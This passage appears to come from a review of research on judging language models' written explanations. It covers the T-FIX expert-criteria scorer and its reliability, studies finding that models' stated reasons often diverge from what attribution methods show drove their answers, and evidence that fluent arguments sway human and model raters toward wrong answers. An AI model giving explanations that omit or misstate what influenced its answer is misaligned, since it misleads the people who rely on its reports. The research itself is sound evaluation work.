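Havaldar and colleagues checked the scoring on 35 explanations, five per task. Two annotators reviewed each one and judged whether the scorer's output was right, partly right or wrong:

| Step | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting into claims | 94% | 0.72 |
| Rejecting and grouping claims | 87% | 0.40 |
| Rating groups against criteria | 92% | 0.41 |

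The annotators were machine learning PhD students trained by the experts, and they were also authors of the paper. They saw the scorer's decisions before making their own, which makes agreement more likely. A stricter test would have had experts score the explanations without seeing the scorer's decisions.

The experts examined 10 to 20 examples for each task and mostly agreed with the scores. They liked that the scorer gave no credit to claims about surgery that mentioned only a position on the screen, such as "the lower part of the image". They mostly disagreed with it on claims that needed more specialised judgment. The scorer gave full credit to a claim that fading at all wavelengths pointed to a type Ia supernova, but the experts would have given it half credit because many other short-lived objects fade in the same way. The scorer also accepted "we" as a sign of solidarity in a comment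 where the word referred to an institution. In the cardiac task, the step meant to merge similar claims had left two nearly identical ones about a regular heart rhythm.

Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a few experts per field. Another expert might have chosen different criteria, and there is no measure of how often two experts would give the same explanation the same score. Without that human baseline, it is hard to say whether 0.56 is a poor score for sepsis. Scoring explanations written by doctors would be an obvious first step.

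GPT-5-mini is also one of the six models it ranks. To test whether the scorer mattered, Havaldar and colleagues scored three tasks again with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and a small Qwen model. They describe the rankings as largely consistent, but only some results were. All three scorers put the Claude models last on the maps, but each put a different model first. On surgery, GPT-5.2-Pro came last when GPT-5-mini was the scorer, second with Gemini and first with Qwen. Across the six models, GPT-5-mini's and Qwen's surgery rankings had a correlation of only about 0.06. There is no clear sign that GPT-5-mini favours itself or related models, but small differences between models mean little. Language models also agreed only weakly with a lawyer in the human rights study by Namazov and colleagues, though T-FIX's written criteria give the scorer more guidance.

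### What a model says and what its answer depended on

The most serious objection to T-FIX is that it never tests the model that wrote the explanation. The scorer receives only the input, the answer and the explanation, so the same explanation would get the same score whichever model wrote it. In five of the seven tasks, the prompt also requires the answer before the explanation, so the written explanation can't have influenced the answer, although some models reason privately before answering.

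Suppose the model in the sepsis example had predicted sepsis because of the nausea drug. Leaving the drug out of its explanation would raise the average score from 0.50 to 0.63. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) calls it an omission when a model's statement leaves out something that influenced the answer, and a false attribution when the statement lists something that had no influence. An explanation could contain both errors and still score 1 on T-FIX.

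In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025) looked for such mismatches on a large scale. They gave two small Llama models multiple-choice questions about common sense and school science. Each model chose an answer and then wrote five explanations for it. An attribution method measured how much each word of the question contributed to the probability of the answer and to the probability of each explanation. If the model drew on the same words for both, the two sets of scores should rank the words similarly.

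The rankings were often quite different. For the larger model on ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the average rank correlation was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a version of integrated gradients. In one example, a model answered that sailing requires windy weather, and "sails" and "windy" strongly influenced its choice. Its most consistent explanation was that wind fills the sails (correlation 0.25), while its least consistent one was about calm seas (0.08). Consistency was almost unrelated to whether the answer was right, as the average correlations for right and wrong answers never differed by more than 0.011.

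A low correlation doesn't prove that an explanation is false. If an explanation discusses why the other options are wrong, its wording will depend on parts of the question that had little influence on the choice. The attribution methods are also unreliable. LIME and integrated gradients picked the same explanation as the most consistent of the five for only about 20% of questions. Admoni and colleagues describe the two methods' rankings as in moderate agreement, but random picks would also match 20% of the time.

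Admoni and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of explanations to prefer the more consistent one. With LIME, the larger model's average correlation on ECQA rose from 0.18 to 0.21, and accuracy barely changed. The gains mostly disappeared when they measured consistency with a different attribution method than the one used in training. Three people also rated 80 explanations for plausibility. The average rating was 2.92 out of 3 before training and 2.88 after, so the raters found nearly all the explanations convincing even though the measured consistency was low.

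Newer and larger models show similar problems. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) tested models including ChatGPT-5 and Claude 4.6 on deciding whether two records describe the same thing. The models gave two kinds of explanation, one naming the words that mattered most and the other naming changes to the records that would reverse the answer. For every model and prompt, the two matched only weakly at the level of single words. In *From Scoring to Explanations* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B listed ten sentences of a lesson transcript as mattering most for rating the teaching. On average, only one or two were among the ten that SHAP ranked highest.

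Researchers could apply the experts' criteria to text more closely connected to the model's behaviour. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses an attribution method to find the passages that influenced an answer, then turns them into sentences. Scoring those sentences against the criteria would show whether experts accept the evidence the method found, though any errors in the attribution would remain. Researchers could also test the stated reasons directly, for example by changing a cited temperature from 39.0 °C to 37.0 °C.

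### Explanations influence the people who rate them

Many studies skip written criteria and ask experts to rate finished explanations. In *PROSLEX* (2026), legal experts rated language models' explanations of which laws applied to Indian court cases. GPT-4 averaged 3.91 out of 4 and DeepSeek 3.83, and most explanations from every model received the top score. The explanations may well have been good, but reading an explanation can also change the rater's view of what is reasonable.

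Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, measured this effect with 100 common-sense questions from two datasets, Social IQA (social situations) and CommonsenseQA (general knowledge). For each question, GPT-4o wrote one argument for and one against the correct answer, and did the same for a wrong answer. People then read one or both arguments about an answer and rated how plausible it was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). Five people rated each combination of answer and arguments. The table shows how the average rating differed from that of people in an earlier study who saw no arguments.

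| Dataset and answer | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, correct | −0.26 | −1.39 | −0.75 |
| Social IQA, wrong | +0.47 | −0.49 | +0.05 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct | −0.44 | −1.08 | −0.65 |
| CommonsenseQA, wrong | +0.45 | −0.45 | −0.17 |

People rated a wrong answer nearly half a point more plausible when they saw an argument for it. The arguments contained no new evidence about the situation and only described circumstances in which the answer could be true. Differences between the people in the two studies could explain some of the changes in ratings, but not the gap between arguments for and against, which Palta and colleagues tested in the same study. Wrong answers scored 0.9 to 1.0 points higher with an argument in favour than with one against.

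Arguments for correct answers made those answers seem less plausible. Palta and colleagues suggest this is because people expect others to say no more than necessary, so an argument for something obvious makes them doubt that it is obvious. If so, an expert might mark down a correct explanation for spelling out too much.

The raters were members of the public judging everyday situations. Specialists might be harder to sway on questions in their own field, where facts constrain the arguments more. But the physicians in the skin disease study often gave up correct answers after seeing passages that seemed to support the model.

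When experts rate an explanation highly after reading it, their ratings are therefore weak evidence that its reasons match the ones they would have given. Experts can reduce this problem by recording their own answer and reasons first, as the dermatologists did when they chose features from a list. Researchers can also include fluent explanations of wrong answers and check whether the ratings fall.

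Language models used in place of experts show the same effect. Palta and colleagues gave the same task to 17 models, and an argument for a wrong answer raised the models' ratings by 0.8 to 1.0 points, about twice as much as it raised people's. T-FIX should be less vulnerable because its scorer compares claims with a fixed list instead of judging how convincing they are.

The same influence may have affected the list of criteria itself, because the experts started with a language model's draft that included citations. They may have kept 90% of it because it was good, or because a plausible draft is easier to accept than to replace. Asking other experts to write criteria for the same tasks without seeing the draft would help show which explanation is right.
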